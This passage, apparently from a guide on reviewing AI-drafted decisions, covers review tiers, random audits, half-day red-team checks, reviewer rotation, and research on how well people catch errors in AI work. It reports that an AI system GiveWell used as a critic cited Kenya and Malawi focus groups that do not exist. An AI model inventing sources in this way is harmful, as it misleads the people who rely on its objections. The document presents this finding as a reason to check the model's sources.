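An owner can avoid review without misstating anything by splitting a large decision into smaller ones. A £30,000 commitment to a marketing agency is in the top tier, but six monthly orders of £5,000 are each in the middle tier, and twelve of £2,500 are each in the low tier. This is often unintentional. A team may try an agency for a month, be pleased with the AI's summary of the results, and renew eleven times without ever making a decision that looked large.

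To prevent a large commitment from being split to avoid review, the owner adds up all commitments within twelve months that either have the same purpose and supplier or depend on the same AI analysis, and the total sets the tier. The EU's 2014 procurement directive similarly forbids public purchasers from subdividing a purchase so that it falls outside the rules, unless objective reasons justify it. A one-month trial is a good reason to split a purchase if the team would stop after a bad month, so the owner should write down beforehand what result would end it.

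Repeated small decisions can have the same effect even when nobody has split up a larger one. If 150 low-tier decisions each month are expense claims that an AI system checks with the same instructions, a mistake in the instructions affects all of them. The company should review those instructions once, in the tier that fits a year's claims taken together, and leave the individual claims in the low tier. In this case, the government practice of classifying each use of AI works better than classifying each decision.

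### Auditing the lowest tier

Reviewers never see most low-tier decisions, so they can't notice when one is in the wrong tier. The random 5% sample is meant to catch these mistakes. Software should draw the sample after owners have assigned the tiers, and owners should not know in advance which decisions will be picked. If reviewers chose the sample, they would return to the owners and subjects they already distrust and miss problems they had not thought of. In half an hour, the auditor can check whether the tier is right and trace one important claim back to its evidence.

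Auditing a small sample reveals misplaced decisions slowly. If 2% of low-tier decisions, about seven a month, belong in a higher tier, a monthly sample of 17 has only about a 30% chance of including at least one of them. Over a year, with 204 decisions audited, the chance of finding one is about 98%, provided that auditors recognise misplaced decisions. A year without any such finding would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 1.5%, or five misplaced decisions a month. If auditors find one, they should check similar recent decisions before blaming the owner, because the most likely cause is a question on the form that several people misread in the same way.

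## Red-team checks and the rotation of reviewers

In the six-hour trace of a top-tier decision at the software company, the reviewer divides the time among many claims and searches for contrary evidence near the end. For a few of the most serious decisions, the company can add a red-team check, in which someone who had no part in the work spends half a day looking for faults in one conclusion.

### How the check differs from other kinds of challenge

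Red-teaming here means challenging a conclusion and the decision based on it. The research group Rethink Priorities uses the word in nearly this sense for one of its services, an outside, sceptical challenge to existing work. In AI, the word usually means attacking a model, for example by trying to get it to give dangerous instructions.

A red-team checker assumes that the case for a decision has a flaw and keeps looking until the time runs out, whereas an ordinary reviewer asks whether the case is sound and can stop once each claim has adequate evidence.

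A red-team checker has to report what she found, even if she found nothing wrong, whereas a devil's advocate only has to argue well against the proposal, whatever she believes.

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a decision has already gone badly and explain why. This is a good way to find weak points in a plan, such as a supplier whose only factory could burn down. But the evidence may still fully support the memo recommending that supplier.

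Sincere dissent comes from someone who thinks the conclusion is wrong, so an organisation can't schedule it, though it can invite dissent and protect the people who offer it.

### Half a day on one claim

The check has six steps, and the first five take about four hours:

1. Choose the claim that the decision most depends on (20 minutes).
2. Rebuild it from the sources, without the AI's text (90 minutes).
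3. Look for the strongest contrary evidence (60 minutes).
4. Change one assumption at a time (30 minutes).
5. Write the finding (40 minutes).
6. Get the owner's written reply before he acts.

Suppose an AI-drafted memo proposes that the software company end its weekend telephone support, which costs £90,000 a year. Last year 88% of the customers who used weekend support renewed their subscriptions, and so did 88% of the others. The memo concludes that ending the service will not reduce renewals.

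The checker begins by asking which claim would change the decision most if it were false. The £90,000 figure could be wrong by a fifth and the plan would still look attractive. Without the claim about renewals, there is hardly any case for the plan, so she chooses that one.

She then puts the memo away and works from the support log and the renewal records. The log lists 200 customers who got through at a weekend, of whom 176 renewed. Of the other 800, 704 renewed. Both renewal rates are 88%, so the memo's arithmetic is right. But as she writes out the comparison, she notices that those 200 customers all had weekend support when they decided to renew, so their renewals are poor evidence of what customers do without it. She might well have missed this with the memo open, because its wording makes the comparison look natural.

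To find contrary evidence, she asks what records would exist if the claim were false. The most useful would be about customers who wanted weekend support and didn't get it. A colleague remembers that illness closed the lines for six weekends in the spring. The support log omits unanswered calls, but the telephone system records them. Fifty customers called on those weekends and no others, and 36 of them (72%) renewed. The memo had counted all 50 among the customers who did not use weekend support.

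Next she works out what the difference could cost. If all 250 weekend callers renewed at 72% instead of 88%, the company would lose 40 customers. At £3,000 a year each, that is £120,000 in the first year, more than the saving. She then changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone. With a drop of 8 percentage points instead of 16, the loss is £60,000 and the closure pays for itself. With fees of £2,000 instead of £3,000, the loss is £80,000 and the closure just about pays. The drop *d* at which the company breaks even is

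250 × *d* × £3,000 = £90,000, so *d* = 12 percentage points

She writes that the memo's figures are accurate but don't support its conclusion. She adds that her own figure comes from only 50 customers, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points. She has shown that nobody has good grounds for saying the closure won't lose money, but she hasn't shown that it would. She also notes that she didn't check whether the people who called on those six weekends had unusually serious problems.

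The owner replies that he is withdrawing the claim and will keep one person on call at weekends, at a cost of £30,000. He could also have gone ahead with the closure if he had accepted the risk to renewals in writing.

Two such checks a month would take eight hours, and the company's three reviewers have an hour and a half to spare, so other staff will have to do most of the checks. The company should also write down which decisions get one. The CIA's history of an earlier attempt, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, describes how its director, William Colby, proposed a formal challenge to intelligence analysis after that war. Nobody set up a unit to do it or issued a directive stating when it should happen. The lessons did contribute to the Red Cell, a unit the agency created after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

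### Whether an appointed critic helps

Most of the research concerns devil's advocates, and whether they help depends on what they are compared with. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments comparing appointed critics with people who believed what they argued. In the first, begun in 1998, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had written the other members' arguments in advance. In some groups one member argued for a high sum, either because she supposedly believed it was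 right or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and her arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in defence of their own position, even though the technique is meant to make people question it.

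*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more credible devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. In some groups, the experimenter asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Some of these participants knew that she really agreed with them, some knew that she believed what she was arguing, and some didn't know her opinion. What they knew about her opinion made no difference. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who faced any of the three devil's advocates, including the one who believed her argument.

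Experiments with real discussions give a milder version of the same result. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups often look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement among members did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate.

Genuine disagreement and a devil's advocate may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups decide repeatedly how to divide money between two alternatives, to see whether they would stick with a losing one. Groups were less prone to this when their members had disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate.

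Waddell, Roberto and Yoon studied teams in which each member held a different clue to the best choice. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict.

*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015) reviewed research on 12 techniques for intelligence analysts and found moderate to strong evidence for three of them, including devil's advocacy. It also found that weighing evidence seems to matter more than seeking evidence against a conclusion, which is a warning for the third step of the check. The 50 unanswered callers were worth finding, but the checker would have misled the owner if she had not said how few they were.

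An appointed critic, then, is probably better than none but worse than one who sincerely disagrees. It is less clear how far this applies to a red-team check, because Nemeth's experiments measured what other people thought and suggested, not whether anyone found an error. The critics also followed scripts, so they couldn't discover anything new, whereas anyone who checks the telephone records can find the unanswered calls. It therefore seems wise to ask the checker to investigate rather than argue, and to have her state at the end what she actually believes, even if she found no serious flaw.

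Lack of motivation is another problem. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, from a book on group decisions, points out that a devil's advocate has little to gain by challenging the majority zealously, and often doesn't. It recommends giving roles to experts who know different things instead. A small organisation can get some of this benefit by asking colleagues privately, before the check, whether they doubt the main claim. A doubter with no stake in the decision is probably the best checker. If the doubter has a stake, such as a support worker who would lose her weekend shifts, someone else can test her objections.

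The Catholic Church has used both kinds of critic. From 1587, an official devil's advocate argued against each proposed saint. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

### What red-teaming changed at GiveWell

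GiveWell, an American non-profit that researches charities and directs donors' money to them, has published detailed accounts of red-teaming its own research. In 2023 a team of its researchers and outside experts spent two weeks on each of its four top charities, asking how GiveWell could be wrong. According to GiveWell's *November 2024 Updates* (2024), the team found four mistakes and ten other issues that needed more work, but nothing that significantly undermined GiveWell's view of the charities.

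According to GiveWell's follow-up report, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025), GiveWell had already known about the ten other issues and had given them low priority. So for most of the list, the critics contributed by reopening doubts that busy colleagues had set aside.

One of the four mistakes, relying on a single source to estimate how much disease there was in each place, accounted for most of the change in GiveWell's funding. When GiveWell's researchers compared several sources, they found that they had underestimated malaria in Chad and overestimated it in the Nigerian state of Anambra. GiveWell then directed more than $29 million in new funding to Chad and decided not to renew a $20 million bed-net campaign in Anambra.

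GiveWell estimates that in 2024 the exercise led it to make about $37 million in grants it would not otherwise have made, and not to make about $20 million in grants it otherwise would have, out of about $340 million. It had predicted between $5 million and $40 million in each direction, a range so wide that the results were likely to fall within it.

Another correction was large but changed no grants. GiveWell had assumed that 5–10% of people would get bed nets without its campaigns. It now estimates that 25–30% of young children would use nets from other sources, which makes the campaigns 20–25% less cost-effective, but they were still worth funding. This is a good reason for a checker with only half a day to start with the claim the decision most depends on, even if another claim looks more likely to be wrong.

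These are GiveWell's own rough estimates, and it also gave itself scores of between 4 and 8 out of 10 for its progress on the 14 issues. The exercise clearly changed decisions. It is harder to establish whether the new grants do more good than the old ones would have done, and GiveWell's estimates of that depend on the same kind of model that the critics were examining. GiveWell also isn't a flat organisation. It has programme directors and, according to its *Research Strategy* (2024), a permanent "cross-cutting" team that reviews the other teams' research and grants.

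### AI as the critic

Between May and September 2025, GiveWell tested whether AI could do some of this work. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes trials in six areas of GiveWell's grantmaking. An AI system first summarised the academic literature in 15 to 20 pages. A model then received that summary and GiveWell's own research, with instructions to list 20 to 30 objections, check whether each was new, and keep the best 15. GiveWell's researchers read the results. Each report took about 75 minutes of human time, compared with two weeks of a team's time for each charity in 2023.

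About 15% of the objections were useful. The researchers picked out 17 issues that deserved more work, including six they hadn't considered. One was that programmes for malnourished children weigh them on admission, when they are at their worst, and again on discharge, so some of the recorded gain would have happened without treatment. GiveWell agreed that its estimates were probably too high. GiveWell had already researched bed nets very thoroughly, and the AI's objections on that topic were rarely new.

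The AI also invented evidence for reasonable worries. It suggested that free chlorine dispensers might lead officials to put off building piped water systems, and cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that don't exist. Anyone who uses AI as a critic therefore has to check the sources for its objections as carefully as those for the memo.

The models in those trials are now more than a year old. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that around 30% of the objections were relevant. In August 2026, GiveWell reported that an AI model it had trained could catch errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations, with human oversight. It reported "more limited success" in using AI to critique its research.

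An outsider who built a different system reported much better results in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026). Some of its AI agents raise objections, and a separate agent checks every citation before a person reads anything. Of 31 objections about water chlorination, 28 passed the system's own filters. GiveWell's 15% is the share of objections that its researchers found useful, so the two rates aren't comparable. The builder concedes that the filters may be too lenient. It is still sensible to have one person or program raise an objection and another check its evidence. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own system with several agents, which did better than its first.

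In the half-day check, the best time to use AI is after the checker has rebuilt the claim herself. She can then ask it for contrary evidence she might have missed, without its list determining where she looks first.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) instead proposes a system in which AI presents a minority member's opinion as its own, to protect that person from social pressure. This could help a new member who doubts a founder's plan but doesn't want to be seen opposing it. It would probably also make the dissent less effective, because Nemeth attributes much of the effect of dissent to the dissenter's visible courage and conviction.

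### Arguments about rotation

Rotation is a separate matter from red-teaming. It concerns who does the checking and for how long, and applies to ordinary reviewers as well.

Supporters of rotation expect a new reviewer to notice what her predecessor had stopped seeing, and to be less close to the people whose work she examines. Rotation also teaches more members how to check evidence, which is particularly useful in a flat organisation, where most of them will own decisions themselves.

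Rotation also has disadvantages. Each new reviewer lacks some of what the previous one knew, such as which supplier used to trade under another name. A reviewer who will soon go back to ordinary work may not want to annoy her future colleagues. And if everyone takes a turn, any two members may start exchanging lenient reviews.

A larger pool makes that trade less tempting. Suppose Ana checks Ben's decision, and the organisation picks the checker for Ana's next decision by lot from the other members of a pool of *n* people. The chance that she gets Ben is 1/(*n* − 1). In a pool of three that is one in two, but in a pool of twelve it is one in eleven, so going easy on Ben will probably gain her nothing.

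GiveWell rotates people through its reviewing team to some extent, and new researchers typically start there as part of their training. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Adam Salisbury, who leads its work on livelihoods, mentions that he used to work with that team. Rotation spreads the skill of criticism through the organisation, but it also means some newcomers are criticising people they may soon work beside.

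### Evidence from factory and company audits

Companies such as large clothing and electronics brands pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits that one large auditing firm had carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the same supplier before. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or less training, when all its members were men, and when the supplier paid for the audit.

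The same data can be used to argue both for and against rotation. Short and her colleagues expected returning auditors to find less because people concentrate on the problems they noticed last time and come to see things as the factory's managers do. But experience teaches auditors what to look for. Auditors' managers told the researchers that experienced auditors can detect child labour even when no children are present on the day of the audit.

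The study counts the violations that auditors reported, since nobody knows the true number, so a low count could mean a lax audit or a better factory. Auditors also visit a factory only briefly, while the cooperative's reviewer eats lunch with the people she reviews. If familiarity makes people lenient, the effect could be stronger in the cooperative, though nobody has measured it there.

Reviews should also lead to improvements, not just reports of violations. In a companion paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially when both were true. Rotating reviewers should therefore still get to know the teams they review and do more than list faults.

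Evidence from internal auditing shows that moving people too freely can do harm. Most Fortune 500 companies systematically rotate staff through internal audit and then into operational management, according to an Institute of Internal Auditors report cited in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015). Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs about the practice, then tested what they had heard against company data. Companies that rotated their auditors had poorer financial reporting than those that did not. Christ and colleagues also found that several safeguards could reduce the effect, including consistent leadership of the audit team and oversight by the audit committee and management.

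This, too, is a comparison between companies that chose different practices, so something else about them may explain part of the difference. It also doesn't separate lost expertise from reluctance to criticise a future boss, and better training would help with only the first. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* gives a reason to address both problems, since it found that internal auditors monitor financial reporting effectively only if they are both competent and independent.

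The two main studies conflict less than they seem to. Short and colleagues looked at whether the same auditor returned to the same supplier, which reassignment can prevent without anyone leaving the job. Christ and colleagues looked at people who left auditing altogether. An organisation can therefore reassign reviewers quite often but replace them more slowly.

### Overlapping terms

The following design tries to do both. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

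In the software company, two of the three reviewers serve for two years, starting a year apart. The third serves for five years, trains the newcomers and keeps the methods and records consistent, much as a permanent head of audit would. Each year one new reviewer joins a colleague with a year's experience and another who normally has more. If the five-year reviewer hands over midway between two of these yearly changes, the company never has two complete beginners at once.

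No reviewer takes two decisions in a row from the same owner. When a newcomer and the long-serving member review a decision together, the newcomer reads the evidence and writes down her view before hearing her colleague's. Otherwise she'll quickly learn to see what her colleague sees, and the company will lose the benefit of a fresh perspective. There is a similar doubt about company audits, where the United States requires the partner in charge to rotate. *The Impact of Fresh Eyes* questions whether changing only that partner makes much difference.

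For red-team checks, the company draws a checker by lot from a pool of about twelve trained staff, unless a suitable doubter has come forward. It excludes anyone whose decision the owner has checked in the past year and anyone who expects to join the owner's team soon. FM Magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* describes a similar safeguard from the Institute of Internal Auditors. If a company appoints a head of audit from another department for a limited time, the audit committee should pay particular attention to how that person covers the department they came from and expect to return to.

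The cooperative's rule of fixed end dates applies here too, so that nobody can use rotation to get rid of an awkward reviewer. Walton College's *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* warns accounting firms about this risk and recommends that they check whether reassigning partners discourages partners from reporting weaknesses in clients' internal controls.

The cooperative has only one reviewer and a deputy, but it can create an overlap by making each deputy the next year's reviewer, so that nobody takes over without having watched a colleague do the job. One member of the elected committee could keep the log for four years and explain old cases to newcomers, but would have no power to hold a decision.

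A long-serving reviewer is valuable for what she remembers, but she is also the most likely to have grown comfortable with her colleagues' work. Her colleagues may not notice, since she trained most of them. The organisation can test her and the newcomers by occasionally planting errors in the work they review.

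## How well reviewers catch errors in AI work

A reviewer could catch every error by flagging every claim, so her detection rate means little without her false alarm rate, which is the share of sound claims she flags.

Suppose a memo makes 100 claims, of which ten are wrong. A reviewer flags six claims, and four of those really are wrong. Her detection rate is 4 in 10, or 40%, and her false alarm rate is 2 in 90, or about 2%. The decision owner may care more that a third of her flags were mistaken. Researchers often combine the errors found, the errors missed and the false alarms in one accuracy score, called F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

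F1 = 2 × errors found / (2 × errors found + false alarms + errors missed)

Her score is 8 / (8 + 2 + 6), or 0.5. A colleague who flagged all 100 claims would have a detection rate of 100% but a score of only 0.18.

### Identical documents with three labels

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, heard two human resources executives recommend this at a conference as a way to raise productivity (The Star, *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*, 2026). Wiles, Hsu and colleagues tested how this practice affects the checking of AI work in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026).

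Researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives who worked in human resources or finance at private companies, then invited them back for an experiment. Of the 857 who took part, 44 failed an attention check, which left 813. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. The human resources managers got job descriptions and the finance managers got budgets, all with errors the researchers had added.

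All managers in a field read the same documents, but the stated author varied at random. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The rest read the same description of Alex, a human employee. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from the stated author and not from the quality of the drafts.

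Across the whole sample, labelling the work as an AI tool's or a person's made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work found about 41% of the errors, and about 30% of their flags were false alarms. Their average score was 0.48, and the human label changed it by 0.001. Managers therefore checked the work about as well under either label, but they missed more than half of the errors in both cases.

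The 41% rate reflects hurried reading. Anyone who got through all five documents had four minutes for each, while the software company allows six hours for one top-tier trace. The labels' true effect may also be larger than measured, because 22% of the managers in the AI tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had written the drafts.

### Companies with AI agents on the chart

In the survey, 23% of managers said that their company already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. For them, the label did make a difference:

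| Managers whose companies list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The right-hand column shows the average for the "AI tool" group plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label. The accuracy score fell by 16%. Press reports usually describe this as a 16% fall in errors found, but the score also counts false alarms. The share of errors found fell by seven percentage points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%.

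Requests for further review rose by 44%. The researchers asked about further review in two ways. When it was free, 98% of the control group, who had the "AI tool" label, wanted it. In the other version, managers who asked for it earned money if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had found most of them. Only 45% of the control group asked. A free request is therefore almost no evidence that someone doubts the work, and a flat organisation that lets owners send anything to its reviewer for free should expect the reviewer to receive nearly everything.

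HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* quotes Wiles explaining that managers think "it's already not my job". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin. When something went wrong at the manager's company, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

The extra requests may have been justified, since most of these managers had found fewer than half of the errors and another review was usually the right choice. Wiles and colleagues also measured how often managers' decisions about whether to ask matched how well they had done. Among managers whose companies list AI agents, the "AI employee" label improved the match by about 17 percentage points. That doesn't prove that they knew how much they had missed, because when most people have done badly, a rise in requests will improve the match even if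 people ask at random.

### How firm the result is

If managers with AI agents on their charts returned for the experiment at the same rate as the others, about 190 of them took part, or a little over 60 for each label. Groups of that size give rough estimates. The label's effect on the accuracy score differed by 8.4 percentage points between companies with and without AI agents on their charts, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 16 points, so the difference could be trivial or almost twice the estimate.

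Researchers who look at many outcomes and subgroups will find some differences by chance. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, lists five kinds of primary outcome, from error detection to feelings about AI. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blogger's account of a later version of the paper, Heil (2026) points out that this split of the sample was not the main one planned in advance. However, error detection, requests and responsibility all moved in the direction the researchers' theory predicted, and the human label did not produce the same pattern. The researchers also could not reproduce the pattern by splitting the managers by company size, industry or their own use of AI.

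Companies chose for themselves whether to put AI agents on their organisation charts. Those that do tend to be larger, and more of them are in technology and finance. The experiment shows that the label affects managers at these companies, but not that putting an agent on the chart made them susceptible to the label.

Wiles and colleagues marked their March 2026 draft containing these tables as preliminary, but the headline results have hardly changed since. HCAMag reports the same 16% from the July version. Heil reports 17% from the later version, with the same figures for further review and responsibility.

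The managers all worked in companies with reporting lines, so the result may not carry over to a cooperative. But a cooperative could easily create similar conditions by giving its AI system a name and an entry in its list of roles. It could just as easily record the system as a tool that the decision owner used. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who is accountable for each agent, setting minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions, and using further review to supplement careful checking rather than replace it.

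Reviewers' descriptions of their own work may not be reliable. In the survey, 66% of managers in organisations that put AI agents on the organisation chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of managers elsewhere. But in the experiment, the first group's average score with the "AI tool" label was no better than that of the other managers (0.44 against 0.49).

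### Automation bias and other reasons for weak checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A direct test compares people given wrong AI advice with people who judge the same case without advice. Wiles and colleagues gave everyone a draft, so their experiment measures the effect of a label, not the effect of having an AI draft.

Overall accuracy can hide automation bias. If a lender's AI system makes recommendations on 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong, a loan officer who accepts them all makes 900 correct decisions but catches none of the errors. Another officer who overturns 50 of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 60 of the right ones catches half of the errors but makes only 890 correct decisions. The same can happen when people oversee an AI system that ranks job applicants. An organisation has to measure reviewers'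 performance separately for cases where the system is wrong and cases where it is right.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding ways an overseer can be effective: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, or correcting errors while relying on the AI where it works well. At its best, the third produces results that neither the person nor the AI could reach alone. Detecting errors requires errors that a person can detect, an overseer able to identify them, and an intervention that works. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A reviewer who sees only the summary page of a memo is in that position.

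People can check AI work poorly even when they aren't biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which rational workers hand too much to AI because checking takes their own effort, while much of the benefit goes to their employer. In this model, tiny differences in people's ability to check can lead to very different behaviour.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one AI draft in ten contains an error, a check takes an hour, and an error that gets through sets the worker back the equivalent of 20 hours. A worker who finds a share *d* of errors saves 0.1 × *d* × 20 hours per check on average, which is more than the hour spent only if *d* is above 50%. Someone who finds 51% of errors will check every draft, while someone who finds 49% will check none. If an error sets the organisation back 100 hours, it would benefit if both checked, since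 even the weaker one would save it 4.9 hours for each hour spent. Protected time for checking helps because workers then give up less of their own time to check.

People who skip the check often leave it to whoever receives the work. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a survey of how people want colleagues to use AI, 187 respondents (18.9%) described having to verify, cut down or redo what others had sent them. One objected to being sent AI-written documents with a request to check their accuracy, because "they're subcontracting the work to ME". Some also noted that polished writing could hide a lack of review. These complaints do not measure errors, but they describe behaviour much like that of the managers who checked less and asked for another review.

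Colleagues may still blame the person who passed the work on. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that pairing an employee with an AI system can make the employee seem more responsible for a bad outcome. This appears to conflict with the Wiles experiment, but the managers in that experiment were dividing responsibility for documents they had just reviewed themselves. The owner of an AI-drafted decision could feel less responsible for it while everyone else holds her more responsible. Naming the decision owner before the work starts at least reveals this disagreement early.

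The AI label can also make people too suspicious. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had, regardless of the quality of the work. Distrusting all AI-assisted work doesn't help reviewers find errors, because it treats sound and unsound reports alike. It also gives staff a reason to hide their use of AI, and a reviewer who doesn't know AI was used won't ask for the instructions and files behind the draft.

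### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss half of the errors, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, the second will on average find half of the errors the first missed. The more they tend to miss the same errors, the fewer the second will find.

Let *m* be the chance that a reviewer misses an error, and suppose that it is the same for both. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The average product of the two reviewers' scores is then the chance that both miss, which would be *m*² if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is the difference between the actual chance and *m*², divided by the variance of one reviewer's score, *m*(1 − *m*). Rearranging gives

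chance that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 50%, this is 25% + *ρ* × 25%:

| Correlation | Both miss | Extra errors the second reviewer finds, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25 |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 17.5 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 2.5 |

Differences in how hard errors are to find can produce a correlation of 0.6 between two reviewers, even if they never confer. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer finds 10%. Each reviewer then finds 50% of all errors. Working separately, they both miss the same 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones. That is 41% of all errors, which gives a correlation of 0.64.

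The remedy is to choose a second reviewer who finds different errors hard to catch. In the cooperative's supplier memo, anyone good with figures could have found the delivery charge, but only someone from the warehouse was likely to remember the bidder's old trading name. If the second reviewer finds 10% of the errors that are easy for the first and 90% of those that are hard for her, together they will find 91% of errors. That compares with 59% when both find the same errors hard, even though neither reviewer is individually any better.

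The correlation between reviewers' misses also affects when a second review is worth its cost. At the software company, a first review that finds half of the errors is worthwhile when an error would cost more than £7,500. If a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, she finds another 25% of the errors, and her review is worthwhile above £150 / (0.04 × 0.25), or £15,000. At a correlation of 0.6, she finds another 10%, and the threshold rises to £37,500.

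These calculations assume that both people try as hard as they would alone. If each checks less carefully because of the other and finds 40% of errors instead of 50%, and the correlation stays at 0.6, the pair will miss 36% + 0.6 × 24%, or 50.4% of errors. That is slightly more than the 50% that one attentive reviewer would miss.

The same approach helps to interpret the Wiles experiment. Heil notes that the researchers did not observe the further reviews that managers asked for, so they could not tell whether these made up for the weaker first check. Let *x* be the share of the remaining errors that a second reviewer would find, and suppose that managers who had missed a lot were no more likely to ask. In companies with AI agents on their charts, the total share of errors found would be

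"AI tool": 37% + 63% × 50% × *x*

"AI employee": 30% + 70% × 72% × *x*

The two are equal when *x* is about 37%. A second reviewer as good as the first would therefore just make up for the loss, and this would take 22 extra reviews for every 100 managers. But the errors left after one review are mostly the harder ones, so the second reviewer would probably find fewer than 37% of them.

Hospitals that ask two nurses to check a high-risk drug can have the second nurse calculate the dose from the prescription without seeing the first nurse's answer. An organisation can check the arithmetic in a memo the same way, since two people working separately should reach the same number. The rest of the memo is harder to check like this. A dose usually has one right answer that takes minutes to calculate, but no calculation will reveal that a memo left out a returned order. To catch omissions like that,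 two reviewers should divide the places to search instead of repeating the same work.

### An AI system as the second reviewer

An organisation might use an AI system instead of a second person to review a memo, because the system can do it in minutes. Reid and colleagues point out that large language models, the technology behind most AI drafting tools, are unreliable in different ways from people. They can produce made-up answers, lose track of long tasks and respond differently to small changes in the wording of a question, and their stated confidence can be wrong. This is a reason to expect a person and an AI system to miss different errors, but it doesn't show how much the errors they miss would differ.

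An organisation can measure how many errors two reviewers catch, separately and together, by giving both the same planted errors. Suppose the software company plants 40, and a person and an AI system check the memos separately. Both find 16 of the errors, the person alone finds 4, the AI alone finds 12, and neither finds the other 8. The person's detection rate is 50% and the AI's is 70%. Together they find 80%, compared with the 85% expected if their misses were independent. The person adds ten percentage points to the AI's rate, and the AI adds thirty to the person's.

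If the AI had also found all 20 of the errors the person found, she would have added nothing, although her own detection rate would still be 50%. A second AI model could have the same problem. If it found 27 of the first AI's 28 errors and one new one, its detection rate would be 70%, but it would raise the share of errors caught by only 2.5 percentage points. The company should therefore choose a second reviewer based on the errors they catch that the first reviewer misses.

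False alarms need the same attention, because a person has to investigate them. Suppose a memo has 50 claims, two of them wrong, and the AI finds 70% of errors but also flags 10% of sound claims. On average it will raise about six flags, nearly five of them mistaken. Investigating all six at ten minutes each takes an hour, all the time the company allows for a middle-tier review.

An AI reviewer's results may also vary from one run to the next. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can do a task) from reliability (whether it does so consistently). The company should run each test memo several times with slightly different instructions and average the results, but it should not count repeated runs as separate reviewers.

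Reid and colleagues observe that AI agents work best where software can verify the output and errors are found quickly. The agents struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the output. An AI reviewer is therefore likely to be most useful for checks with a definite answer.

As in a red-team check, the human reviewer should do her own work before consulting the AI system. Otherwise, the company can't tell what she and the system each contributed, and she may drop a good objection because the system answers it fluently. If she asks the system about a doubt, she should look in the reply for a passage or row of data she can check, because even a persuasive argument adds no evidence on its own.

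### Measuring an organisation's own detection rate

Ordinary records can't show what share of errors reviewers find, because nobody knows how many there were. Planting a known number of errors makes it possible to calculate the share that reviewers find.

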